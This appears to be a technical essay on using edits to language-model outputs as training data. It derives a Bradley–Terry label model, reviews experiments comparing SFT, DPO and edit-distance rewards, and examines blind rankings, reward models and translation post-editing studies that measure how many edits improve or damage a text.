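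$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

The left side is the probability that the user edits $y$ into $y'$, divided by the probability that the same user would edit $y'$ into $y$. The equation sets this ratio equal to the ratio of the two texts' probabilities under the ideal model. Multiplying out gives $\pi_*(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x,y) = \pi_*(y' \mid x)\,q(y \mid x,y')$, a condition known as detailed balance. So if the ideal model wrote the originals, users would turn $y$ into $y'$ as often as they turned $y'$ into $y$, and their editing would leave the distribution of responses unchanged.

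### From edits to the Bradley–Terry formula

Suppose the data contain an edit pair made of the texts $y$ and $y'$. Either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. The chance that $y'$ is the revision, and therefore gets the label "chosen", is the probability of the first history divided by the probability of both. Leaving out the prompt $x$ for brevity:

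$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \cdot \dfrac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}}$$

The balance equation replaces the last fraction with a ratio of ideal probabilities, and the formula for $\pi_*$ turns that into costs. The factor $Z$ drops out because both texts answer the same prompt:

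$$\frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)} = \frac{\pi_*(y)}{\pi_*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\; e^{-(c(y)-c(y'))/\beta}$$

When this goes back into the previous line, the probabilities under the starting model cancel as well:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c(y)-c(y'))/\beta}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y)-c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $-c/\beta$ as the quality score. Misra and colleagues end the derivation in their main text with $\sigma(c(y)-c(y'))$, which is correct only if $\beta$ is 1. A lemma in their appendix has the right version.

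Leaving out the division by $\beta$ noticeably changes the result. If the original has an expected edit cost of 0.8, the revision has a cost of 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the cost difference divided by $\beta$ is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. Without the division, the result would be 0.62. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same two costs give more than 99%. In this theory, $\beta$ therefore sets how heavily drift counts in training and also describes how consistently users edit in the right direction. Developers can freely choose the weight on drift, but how consistently users edit depends on the users.

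The factor also affects DPO. Written in terms of the two models, the label probability is the expression inside the DPO loss with a multiplier of 1. Misra and colleagues use that version in their proofs, but in their experiments they use the standard loss with a multiplier of 0.1 or 0.5. Under their assumptions, the smaller multiplier would lead to a model that has moved further from its starting point than $\pi_*$.

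### How often edits must go the wrong way

Suppose the model writes the worse response (cost 0.8) and the better one (cost 0.3) 1,000 times each. If users turn the worse into the better 100 times, then by the balance equation they turn the better into the worse about 37 times. Always labelling the revision as chosen gives the right label to 100 of these 137 edit pairs, the same 73% as before, and the wrong label to 37. This labelling is sound here because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for the wrong labels, and their frequency shows how close the two responses are in quality.

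The lead implied by the labels therefore depends on the rate of these reverse edits. If users made 5 of them instead of 37, the labels would imply a lead of 3 points instead of 1. If they made 100, the labels would imply that the two responses were equally good. Developers can't measure this rate from an ordinary dataset, because a long text hardly ever appears both as an original and as somebody else's revision. They could estimate it by giving editors finished revisions as if they were fresh drafts and checking how often the edits lead back toward the old version, although exact reversals would be rare.

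The balance equation fails for an editor who never makes a mistake. Such an editor corrects the wrong year in the Everest answer and never replaces the right year with the wrong one, so the ratio on the left side is infinite, and no finite difference in cost can match it. The labels are all correct, but they no longer indicate how much better the revision is. Berger and colleagues' description of post-edits as deterministic preferences would imply the same. The equation also fails for an editor who always changes "difficult" to "hard" and never changes it back, and that editor's labels make a matter of taste look as certain as the correction of the year.

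A less obvious difficulty is that $\pi_*$ includes the starting model's probabilities, and people often revise a response into something the model was unlikely to write. Suppose the better response is a hundred times less probable under the starting model than the worse one, with the same costs as before. The balance equation then requires the rate of good edits to be 0.027 times the rate of reverse edits, so a user who turns 1% of the worse responses into the better one would have to turn 37% of the better ones into the worse one. Out of 10,000 copies of the worse response and 100 of the better, this again yields 100 good edits and 37 bad ones, so the formula still gives 73%. But it is hard to believe that a user would behave like this, since people don't know how probable a text is under the model and have no reason to edit as if they did.

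Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who satisfies the equation. The user receives one of $N$ possible responses and, whichever it is, returns the best one with a fixed probability and each of the others with a smaller, equal probability. With ten responses, the user might return the best one 55% of the time and each of the other nine 5% of the time. The equation then holds for one particular value of $\beta$, provided the starting model is equally likely to write each of the ten. The example proves that the assumption is consistent, but this user isn't really editing, because the response they return doesn't depend on the one they received.

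The derivation also requires the originals to come from the same model that DPO uses as its frozen reference. If the originals came from $\pi_*$, edits between any two responses would be equally common in both directions, and the labels would be random. Older systems produced the originals in Amazon's translation data, so those data do not meet this requirement unless the developers account for the older systems' probabilities.

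### What the theorems guarantee

For their theorem on supervised fine-tuning, Misra and colleagues also assume that the user turns any original response into the best possible one with probability at least $\gamma$. Combined with the balance equation, this implies that one round of editing reduces the distance between the mix of responses and the ideal mix to at most $1-\gamma$ times its previous value. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of responses. If the original responses are 0.6 away from the ideal mix and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the revisions are at most 0.45 away.

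With enough data, SFT matches the mix of revisions, but more data does not remove the error left in them. SFT is the best choice when users' edits remove nearly all the error or when the starting model was already close to the ideal. The theory also suggests reducing the remaining error by retraining on the revisions, releasing the new model, collecting edits to its responses, and repeating. Each round brings the model closer to the ideal, and Misra and colleagues prove that the average regret of this procedure tends to zero.

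DPO on the edit pairs has no such floor, because its guaranteed error approaches zero as the number of pairs grows, even if users make only partial repairs. But it relies on the balance equation for its labels and on coverage, which means the pairs must be informative about the kinds of responses the trained model will write. When coverage is good, DPO can need far fewer examples than the alternatives.

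One step in the proof for DPO does not hold for ordinary edits. Misra and colleagues define coverage on pairs in which one text comes from the starting model and the other is an independent draw from $\pi_*$, and then treat the edit pairs as if they had this form. They would have it if users ignored the original and wrote a fresh response from $\pi_*$, but then the revisions would already follow the ideal mix, and SFT would reach the target too. Measuring coverage on the actual edit pairs repairs the proof. However, a revision usually stays close to its original, so the pairs may provide little information about other responses, and training could need many more of them.

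The third option is to train a function to predict the edit distance between a response and the user's revision, then use reinforcement learning to make the model write responses with a low predicted edit distance. The guarantee for this method doesn't depend on the balance equation. The method works best when edit distance is a simple function of the response and the starting model already writes good responses reasonably often. The theorem applies to a cautious version of the method, which assigns each response the highest edit distance consistent with the data. Misra and colleagues call this version impractical to compute in general, and they left it out of their experiments.

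### An experiment with simulated users

The experiments build on PRELUDE, a pair of writing tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. A model either summarizes a document or turns notes into an email, and a simulated user edits the result to suit a hidden list of preferences that depends on the kind of document. For encyclopedia pages the list is "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", while for movie reviews it includes a question-and-answer style. The writing model receives neither the list nor the kind of document, so it has to infer both.

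PRELUDE was originally a test for a method that involves no training. A language model looks at a user's past edits, describes what the user seems to want, and adds the description to later prompts. This cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Three people also edited some of the summaries. They left 60% of the method's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those by a model that knew the hidden preferences. But the researchers had told these people which preferences to edit for, so the results do not establish that GPT-4 edits as real users would.

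Misra and colleagues kept the design but trained the writing model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used Qwen 3 32B to simulate the user. They collected 20,000 summarization examples and 10,000 email examples from each of two versions of this user. The strong user edits to satisfy every preference on the list. The weak user edits for only a few of them each time, to imitate a person who makes only small repairs. Both have the same target text, but the weak user's revisions are further from it.

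They then tested each trained model on 200 new prompts, always with the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's response, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on revisions | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
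| DPO on edit pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for SFT fit the theory. SFT cut the cost of summaries almost in half when it learned from the strong user's edits and barely helped when it learned from the weak user's. DPO did better than SFT with the weak user's edits in both tasks, which also fits the theory.

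The theory does not explain why DPO on the strong user's edits produced worse summaries than no training. The same thing happened when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user, with a cost of 0.97 after DPO and 0.85 without training. This may be partly because models trained with DPO, alone or with SFT, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit. Misra and colleagues cut a response off once it had repeated 200 characters in a row, and applied this rule to every method to keep the comparison fair. The DPO results therefore depend on a fix that a real product would also need.

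Repetition can't fully explain the result, though. The edit distance between two texts is never greater than the length of the longer one, so an average above 1 means that the user's version was sometimes longer than the model's response. In those cases the user had to add text as well as delete it. DPO can also go wrong because the two texts in a pair are so similar. Adding the SFT loss reduced the average from 1.08 to 0.21, which suggests that the model needed to be trained directly toward the revision as well as away from the original.

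The last method in the table, switching, keeps all the trained models and learns during use which one gets edited least. Misra and colleagues recommend it because its largest shortfall in any of the four settings, 0.159, is the lowest of any method. The combined loss has a largest shortfall of 0.161, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Switching was not the best method in any single setting, and for emails with the strong user's edits, DPO alone was clearly better on average.

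The experiment used a simulated user, and Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users for future work. They also don't report how often the simulated user turns a better text into a worse one, so the experiment does not test the balance equation. The simulated user is a model explicitly instructed to satisfy a list, so it may rarely make such edits. If so, the assumption behind DPO's guarantee was false, but DPO still lowered the cost in three of the four settings.

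### What edit distance leaves out

Both the theory and the test treat a response as better when the user changes less of it. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) object in *PREDICT* that edit distance can contradict the preference it is supposed to measure. They asked GPT-4o for a haiku about hot dogs, then another haiku, then a single short sentence on the same subject. The edit distance from the first haiku was 17 to the second haiku and 16 to the sentence. The sentence therefore counts as slightly closer to the first haiku than the second haiku does, even though it would not satisfy a user who wanted a haiku.

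The difference of one token is small, and these are three separately written texts. An editor who starts from a nearly suitable response would leave most of it alone, which makes edit distance more meaningful. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested edit distance more broadly, with models that knew different parts of PRELUDE's hidden lists. If edit distance works, models that know more of the list should need fewer edits, so the correlation between knowledge and edit distance should be close to −1. With distance adjusted for length, roughly as in Misra and colleagues' experiment, the correlation was −0.50 for summaries and 0.05 for emails. When the simulated user wrote its own version from scratch, the correlation for summaries weakened to −0.18. With editing, a different measure of how well a model knew the list gave somewhat stronger correlations, −0.60 for summaries and −0.24 for emails.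 Edit distance is therefore a rough guide for summaries and a poor one for emails.

The Everest answer shows how this can affect training. Suppose an editor always corrects a wrong year and always changes "difficult" to "hard". A response with the wrong year and the word "hard" needs 1 character of editing, while one with the right year and the word "difficult" needs 9. A model trained to minimize edit distance would therefore prefer the false answer. The edit pairs don't have this fault, because their labels record only which response is the revision, and the pair with the corrected year favors the true answer. Misra and colleagues' theorems allow any measure of editing effort, so a developer could give factual corrections more weight than changes of wording. But someone would then have to decide which edits matter, and edit logs were attractive because they avoided that decision.

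Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found that the original can influence what the user writes. In one example, a simulated user wanted a summary for young children, and the model mistakenly wrote it as questions and answers. The user made the language childlike but kept the questions and answers. When the same user wrote a summary from scratch, it used ordinary paragraphs. A model fine-tuned on the revision would learn a format that the user had never asked for. Training on the edit pair would do little to correct this, since both texts share the format. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues solved the problem in their benchmark by having the user and the model write separately. This removes the original's influence, but the user's text is then a demonstration instead of a revision.

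## Whether independent readers prefer the revision

Misra and colleagues' theory allows for some revisions that are worse than their originals, but only readers who don't know which version is the revision can show how many there are. An editor's own score is weak evidence, because an editor who thought the revision was worse would have undone it. A program's score is useful only to the extent that it agrees with readers. One collection of edited prose, mostly fiction, has all three measurements for largely the same texts, so they can be compared.

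### Professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) describe the LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished) corpus. They took published paragraphs, mostly fiction from the *New Yorker*, and had GPT-4o write a question that each paragraph could answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered about a third of the 1,057 questions with a new paragraph of around 200 words, under instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers, all graduates or students of creative-writing programs, then edited these paragraphs for $100 per batch of 25. Each batch took about three hours.

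The writers assigned each edit to one of seven faults: awkward wording, poor sentence structure, unnecessary exposition, cliché, purple prose (overly ornate writing), lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense. The first four account for 83% of the 8,035 edits. All seven are faults of style, and nobody checked the paragraphs for factual errors. Excluding deletions, 30% of the edits changed the meaning, according to an automatic measure with an admittedly arbitrary cut-off. In one, the writer replaced a vague phrase about "unsaid words" with a secret a character had kept about her boyfriend. Inventing a detail like this is a good edit in a short story, but it would make a factual answer less accurate.

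After editing a paragraph, the writer scored the original and the revision from 1 to 10. Some writers were much harsher than others (one gave originals a median of 7, another a median of 2), so the researchers rescaled the scores to make them comparable. On the new scale, fiction by all three models averaged 4.5 before editing. Non-fiction averaged 5.2 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 5.0 for Llama. The researchers plot the scores after editing but give no average. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, gives one example, in which a paragraph about someone waiting in a car during a rainstorm went from 3.3 to 7.0.

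These scores mostly reflect what the editors thought of their own work. Each writer gave both scores after about seven minutes of editing, and the researchers included them partly to keep writers motivated by having them notice how much they had improved the text. The edit counts are more informative. Originals scored 2 received 10.2 edits on average, but those scored 10, the top of the scale, still received 2.4. Those originals had little or no room to improve, so many of the edits to them were probably matters of taste.

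Three of the writers also edited the same 50 paragraphs independently. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the text one writer marked for editing that another writer also marked. The average was 0.57, or 0.23 if the two writers also had to name the same fault. Some of that overlap is due to chance, since a writer who marks half of a paragraph will cover about half of anybody else's marks.

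The writers agreed even less about how to fix a fault. All three objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One cut it down to "The numbers stared back" and another deleted it. The third changed it to numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height", which is hardly plainer than the original. Using these edits as preference pairs would count all three as improvements.

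### Blind rankings

To avoid relying on the editors' opinions of their own work, the researchers rehired 12 of the 18 writers as judges. Each judge read three versions of a paragraph in random order: the original, a writer's revision and a machine's revision. Nobody told the judges how the versions differed, and no judge saw a paragraph they had already read or edited. The researchers asked them to rank the versions by overall quality and ignore length. Three judges ranked each of 200 sets, which gave 600 rankings.

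The model that had written the paragraph also produced the machine revisions. Its prompt contained 25 examples of writers' repairs for each kind of fault. In half of the sets the model had to find the faulty passages itself, and in the other half it received the passages the human editor had marked.

| Version | Average rank | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's revision | 1.50 | 65% | 20% | 15% |
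| Machine's revision | 1.99 | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| Original | 2.51 | 9% | 31% | 60% |

The averages combine the two halves of the experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the 65% and 60% shares, and the other shares follow from these and the averages, to within about a percentage point.

Edit pairs depend on how often the writer's revision beat the original. The table doesn't give this figure, but it can be worked out to within a narrow range. The original can only rank above the revision if the original comes first or the revision comes last. The original came first in 9% of the rankings and the revision came last in 15%, and some rankings may have had both. The original therefore won in 15% to 24% of the rankings, and the revision won in 76% to 85%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the revision a lead of 1.2 to 1.7 points.

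This is good evidence for the edit-pair assumption, at least for this kind of text. Always labeling the revision as better would match about four in five judgements by people who had no part in the edit. But about one in five did not match, even though skilled editors were revising mediocre originals.

The judges were also not fully independent. They came from the same group as the editors, had similar training, and had each spent hours removing the same seven faults from similar paragraphs. They probably recognized phrases in the originals that they had been paid to cut elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that the edits usually succeeded by a standard that editors and judges shared. People reading for pleasure might choose differently, and the researchers warn that their results may not generalize beyond trained creative writers.

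Agreement among the judges was 0.505 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers call this moderate, but with three judges per set, random rankings would average 0.33. Three judges who each favored edited text as strongly as the averages in the table, and otherwise ranked at random, would reach 0.50. So the judges generally preferred revisions, but this figure isn't evidence that they agreed on which revisions were exceptions, which makes it hard to find the bad labels by asking one more reader.

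By the same reasoning, the machine's revision beat the original in 66% to 75% of the rankings. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing recognizable faults, which a model from 2024 could do once it had examples. The model's average rank was 1.99 whether or not it was shown where the human editor had found fault. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the models had difficulty rewriting the faulty passages rather than finding them. The models were good at simplifying ornate sentences but bad at adding detail. For example, after a line about a character's irritation turning into calm, the writer added that the noise "meant that she wasn't the only one awake at this hour", while the model added a hypnotic thumping and a "trance-like state".

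The researchers also claim that pairing a text with its own revision makes judges agree more than they do in ordinary comparisons. The experiment can't support this, because nobody ranked unrelated drafts under the same conditions.

### Reward models trained on the pairs

If revisions are usually better, a model trained on enough edit pairs should learn to recognize good writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* tests this on a larger version of LAMP with 1,282 pairs, 1,000 of them for training. Chakrabarty and colleagues used each pair in two ways. In the first, the model was given both paragraphs and had to pick the better one, with the revision always counted as better. Every pair appeared in both orders so that the model could not rely on position. In the second, the model was given one paragraph at a time and had to predict the score its editor had assigned it. All the training labels came from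 the editors rather than from blind readers.

The most accurate model was a version of ModernBERT trained on both tasks together. ModernBERT processes text but does not generate it. Versions of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. Llama scored 57.6% on the team's benchmark when trained only to choose between paragraphs, and 70.2% when the training examples included Claude's explanations of why one paragraph was better.

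The benchmark has 4,729 test items from five sources. Four of the sources count each pair twice, once in each order, so there are 3,344 different pairs:

- *Synthetic Mirror* pairs paragraphs by acclaimed *New Yorker* authors with imitations by GPT-4o or Claude.
- *Style Mimic* pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by students of creative writing.
- *Art or Artifice* has 12 *New Yorker* stories, each with three machine-written stories on the same premise.
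- LAMP contributes pairs from sets of unedited, machine-edited and writer-edited paragraphs that professional writers had ranked.
- LM Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two language models.

The table gives the accuracy of the best edit-trained model, the AI detector Pangram, and GPT-4o given no examples. The detector counts whichever text looks less machine-made as better. Guessing would score 50%.

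| Source | Texts | Basis of the label | Pairs | Edit-trained model | AI detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human–AI | Human author assumed better | 560 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
| Style Mimic | Human–human | Famous author assumed better | 150 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Art or Artifice | Human–AI and AI–AI | Three experts | 72 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| LAMP | AI text, edited or unedited | Three writers | 603 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
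| LM Arena | AI–AI | Website users | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | | | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The headline accuracy of 74% is an average over five sources, weighted equally regardless of how many pairs each has. Weighting every test item equally lowers it to 70%. Readers compared the texts for only three of the five sources, and the average accuracy on those three is 68%.

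### Good writing or human writing

The detector does not measure quality, yet it beats every language model in the comparison that was not trained on the edits. The edit-trained model may also be acting partly as a detector. Every training pair contrasted an unedited language-model paragraph with one that a person had edited, so learning to recognize signs of human editing would have been enough to lower the loss.

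Synthetic Mirror can't settle the matter because it labels the human paragraph as better on the grounds that a human wrote it. The detector gets every pair right. The edit-trained model scores 99.8%, but we would expect that equally from an excellent judge of prose and from a model that only recognizes machine-made text.

In LM Arena, where both texts come from machines, the edit-trained model predicts users' votes no better than chance (the margin of error is about two points either way). Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes are broader and noisier than experts' judgements. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o3 agreed with the same votes 59.6% of the time. Ordinary users may want something different from creative-writing graduates, in which case the model could have learned the editors' standard quite well and still be useless for predicting these users'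 choices.

Style Mimic is the best evidence that the model learned more than authorship, because people wrote both passages. The detector performs at chance there, while the edit-trained model still scores 67.3%. But the labels assume that the famous author always wrote the better passage, and the result depends heavily on the version of the model, even though all versions learned from the same edits. ModernBERT trained only to predict scores reached 59.3%, and the Llama versions ranged from 36% to 54%.

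On LAMP, the edit-trained model scores 72.6%, well above the detector's 56.5%. But a rule that ignores the text and always ranks the writer's revision first, the machine's revision second and the original last would have matched 72% to 75% of the individual choices between two versions in the blind rankings. It would probably match majority verdicts, which the benchmark uses, even more often. The model may therefore have learned little more than how to tell which kind of editing a paragraph has had.

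On LAMP, GPT-4o's judgments matched the writers' verdicts only 37.8% of the time and o3's 41.4%, both worse than tossing a coin. A developer who used either model to confirm that these revisions were improvements would often have got the wrong answer. In one example, a language model rated a machine-written restaurant scene above a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, and its explanation cited the machine version's emotional depth. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may judge differently, but a developer would need to check their judgments against readers' before relying on them.

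A later experiment in the same work explicitly used authorship to set the labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that their model failed to reward the best human writing because it had been trained only on edited machine text. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each with a score of 7.5. They assigned these scores by group, without rating the paragraphs individually. When the writing prompts were short, the retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models median scores between 4.8 and 6.6. The gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but the model had also been trained to score award-winning authors higher.

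### Fresh readers and machine-made revisions

The team also tested the edit-trained model on new texts with new judges. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on LAMP's edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring one, with three writers ranking each set.

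The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The reward model's scores matched the writers' preferences on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% of pairs whose scores were more than a point apart. They matched an individual writer's preference only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

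The 66% is a narrower result than it seems because it doesn't test whether the reward model can recognize a revision that made the draft worse, which would be its most useful ability on an edit log. The researchers had removed every revision that scored below its draft, so the reward model ranked every set in the same order, with the top-scoring revision first, a random revision second and the draft last.

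The comparison between the two revisions is more informative. The same system generated both, so neither contained human writing for the model to detect, and the writers still tended to prefer the one with the higher score. The scores therefore carry some information about what trained writers like, even if the model bases them on how little the prose sounds like a machine. Scoring ordinary edit logs this way could do harm, because a clumsy human edit may also make a text sound less like a machine and so raise its score.

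Chakrabarty and colleagues also applied the experts' edits to LAMP's test paragraphs one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the model was trained only on paragraphs with no edits or all of them. The scores therefore respond to small changes. But because the model's training rewarded edited text, this isn't separate evidence that each edit was an improvement.

### When the human text loses

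In all of these tests, the human revision began as a machine's text and kept much of it. People who write from scratch have no such text to build on, and what they write can lose the comparison. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, had online workers write answers to 1,000 general instructions, with one to two minutes for each. The researchers limited the time deliberately, to study what happens when people supervise a model on tasks that they do badly themselves.

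Their method, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the training data. It splits the human answers into two halves and trains a copy of the model on each. Each copy then answers the questions in the half it has not seen, so it can't repeat a memorized answer. An annotator compares the two answers to each question, and the model's answer can replace the human one if the annotator prefers it. In this study the researchers replaced at most a tenth of the answers per round, starting with those where the annotator was most confident. They then trained a fresh model on the improved set and repeated the process.

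In both rounds, annotators chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions. For example, one worker who was asked to explain a random forest described an unmapped stretch of woodland. The model correctly explained that it is a machine-learning method based on many decision trees, even though equally hurried people had written the answers it was trained on. Ye and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the model gained in its first stage of training. Fine-tuning on imperfect answers leads the model to use some of that knowledge without copying every mistake.

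Refinement improved the final model more than DPO did with the same number of comparisons per round. However, GPT-4o was the judge in this part of the study, and Synthetic Mirror shows that GPT-4o can strongly favor machine-written prose. Refinement puts more machine-written answers into the training data, so some of its advantage may come from this bias. The bias can't explain all of it, because refinement also beat DPO on mathematics and database queries, where the researchers could check the answers automatically. Small models replaced the human workers in those experiments.

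Machine text was not better by default either. When the researchers replaced answers in their simulations without first comparing the old and new ones, the trained model got worse. Ye and colleagues write that the data will improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if both answers are equally likely to be better, but not in general. Suppose the model's answer is better for only 10 questions out of 100, and the annotator is right 60% of the time. The annotator will make 6 good replacements and 36 bad ones. The data will improve if most of the replacements are improvements, which depends on how good the existing answers are.

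### Editing better originals

The same arithmetic applies to editors. Even a mediocre editor will improve more originals than he or she spoils if most of them are poor, but the same editor may do more harm than good if nearly all of them are good, unless he or she knows when to leave a text alone.

LAMP's originals came from models released in 2024, and the editors scored them at about the middle of the scale. In the blind rankings, the writers' revisions led by roughly 1.4 points in the Bradley–Terry model, which means that a reader prefers the revision 80% of the time. If a better model's drafts halved that lead, the figure would fall to 67%, and halving it again would lower it to 59%. The labels would stay the same, so detecting the change would require a new blind test with originals from that model.

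The workers' hurried answers are a reason for caution about heavy edits in particular. An editor who rewrites a whole response relies on their own writing ability, as those workers did, and may write worse than the model. Correcting one wrong date requires only knowing the right date, and it keeps everything the model did well.

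## Cosmetic edits and edits that make a response worse

When readers prefer a revision to the original, they are judging all of its changes together, including any that made no difference or made the response worse. Someone has to judge each edit separately to find out which ones are improvements.

### Four outcomes

An edit can turn out in one of four ways, shown here with changes to an answer about the first ascent of Everest:

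| Outcome | Effect on the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Removes something false, ungrammatical or contrary to the instructions | "1954" becomes "1953" |
| Improvement of degree | Makes an acceptable passage better for the readers who matter | "in May 1953" becomes "on 29 May 1953" |
| Cosmetic change | Leaves the quality the same for those readers | "difficult" becomes "hard" |
| Damage | Makes the passage worse | "1953" becomes "1954" |

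Only repairs and improvements of degree justify marking the revision as chosen. But most revisions contain several changes, so the label can still be correct even if some of them are cosmetic or harmful.

Some edits are hard to classify. An editor who changes 1954 to 1955 when both dates are wrong has noticed a real fault, but the change is cosmetic by these definitions because the reader is no better off.

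Whether an edit counts as an improvement can also depend on who the text is for. Suppose a newspaper's house style requires "climber" where the model wrote "mountaineer". The change is a repair for the newspaper, because the original broke a rule, but it is cosmetic for a general-purpose model whose users have never heard of that rule. A developer who wants to use such edits should put the style guide in the prompt, so that the model learns to follow a guide rather than to avoid a word.

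Cuts need particular care because they can remove words that keep a claim accurate. Suppose the original says that Hillary and Tenzing were the first people "known to have reached" the summit of Everest, and an editor shortens this to "to reach". The sentence reads more smoothly but claims too much, because George Mallory and Andrew Irvine disappeared high on the mountain in 1924 and nobody knows whether they got to the top. An editor could easily make this cut while trimming a wordy answer, but it makes the response worse. If the same sentence began with "it is worth noting that", cutting that phrase would improve it.

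### How often editors change what was already right

Translation researchers have counted such edits. In her 2013 doctoral thesis, Giselle de Almeida calls a change "preferential" if the machine translation would have been grammatical, intelligible and accurate without it. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, report that preferential changes made up 16% to 25% of the cases de Almeida analysed, depending on the language pair, and that editors introduced new errors in about 5% of them.

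For their own study, Koponen and Salmi used five translation students' edits to a Finnish machine translation of the BBC's instructions for sending in material. For each edit, the researchers asked whether the result was correct and whether the change was necessary to make the sentence comprehensible, grammatical or accurate. The answers depended partly on the assignment. The students had been told to keep as much of the machine's text as possible, so the researchers counted edits that made the forms of "you" consistent as unnecessary. They note that consistency would matter more in a full edit.

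Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, applied the same method to 33 students and three types of translation system. Two researchers judged most of the edits independently and agreed 90% of the time on whether an edit was necessary.

In *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)*, Bodart, Piette and Lefer studied 30 French texts that master's students had edited to a publishable standard. Two raters first marked the errors in the machine translation, then classified every edit by whether it touched a marked error and what it achieved.

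| Study and text | Edits | Successful repairs | Preferential changes | Failed or partial repairs | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koponen and Salmi, mixed systems | 679 | 56% | 35% | 3% | 5% |
| Koponen and colleagues, neural system | 1,667 | 60% | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| Koponen and colleagues, rule-based system | 1,972 | 34% | 61% | 2% | 3% |
| Koponen and colleagues, statistical system | 1,499 | 67% | 26% | 4% | 2% |
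| Bodart and colleagues, neural system | 1,115 | 26% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

The shares are calculated out of all edits. The 38% that later studies often quote from Koponen and Salmi is the share of correct edits that were unnecessary.

Some preferential changes improve an already acceptable passage, so not all of them are cosmetic. The Finnish studies do not separate these improvements from cosmetic changes, but Bodart and colleagues do. They counted 149 preferential edits that added value and 227 that were unnecessary, such as replacing one French word for animal "tests" with another. The raters disagreed about another 95 and did not try to resolve them because they considered the distinction too subjective. If incomplete repairs count as improvements, 45% of the students' edits made the text better, or 53% if all the disputed edits did too. Since 18% introduced an error, helpful edits outnumbered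 harmful ones by roughly two and a half or three to one.

Bodart and colleagues conclude that the edited texts were worse overall than the raw machine translation, even though they counted fewer errors after editing. Across all 30 copies, the machine translations contained 1,480 marked errors. The students removed 291 and introduced 196. The conclusion could still be right if the new errors were more serious than the ones removed, but the raters did not grade errors by severity.

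The share of new errors is much higher in the French study than in the Finnish ones, probably because its raters also judged style and terminology. They marked only the errors that students at this level should be able to catch, and a stricter list would have counted some preferential changes as repairs. Experienced professionals might also edit differently from students.

The three rows for Koponen and colleagues come from the same students with the same instructions, yet the preferential share ranges from 26% to 61%. In the rule-based translation, three-quarters of the deletions were correct but unnecessary. Koponen and Salmi had found earlier that most unnecessary deletions removed personal pronouns, which Finnish allows but often does not need. A harmless quirk that a system repeats in every sentence can therefore produce many cosmetic edits, and a rate measured on one model's drafts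 may not apply to the next model's.

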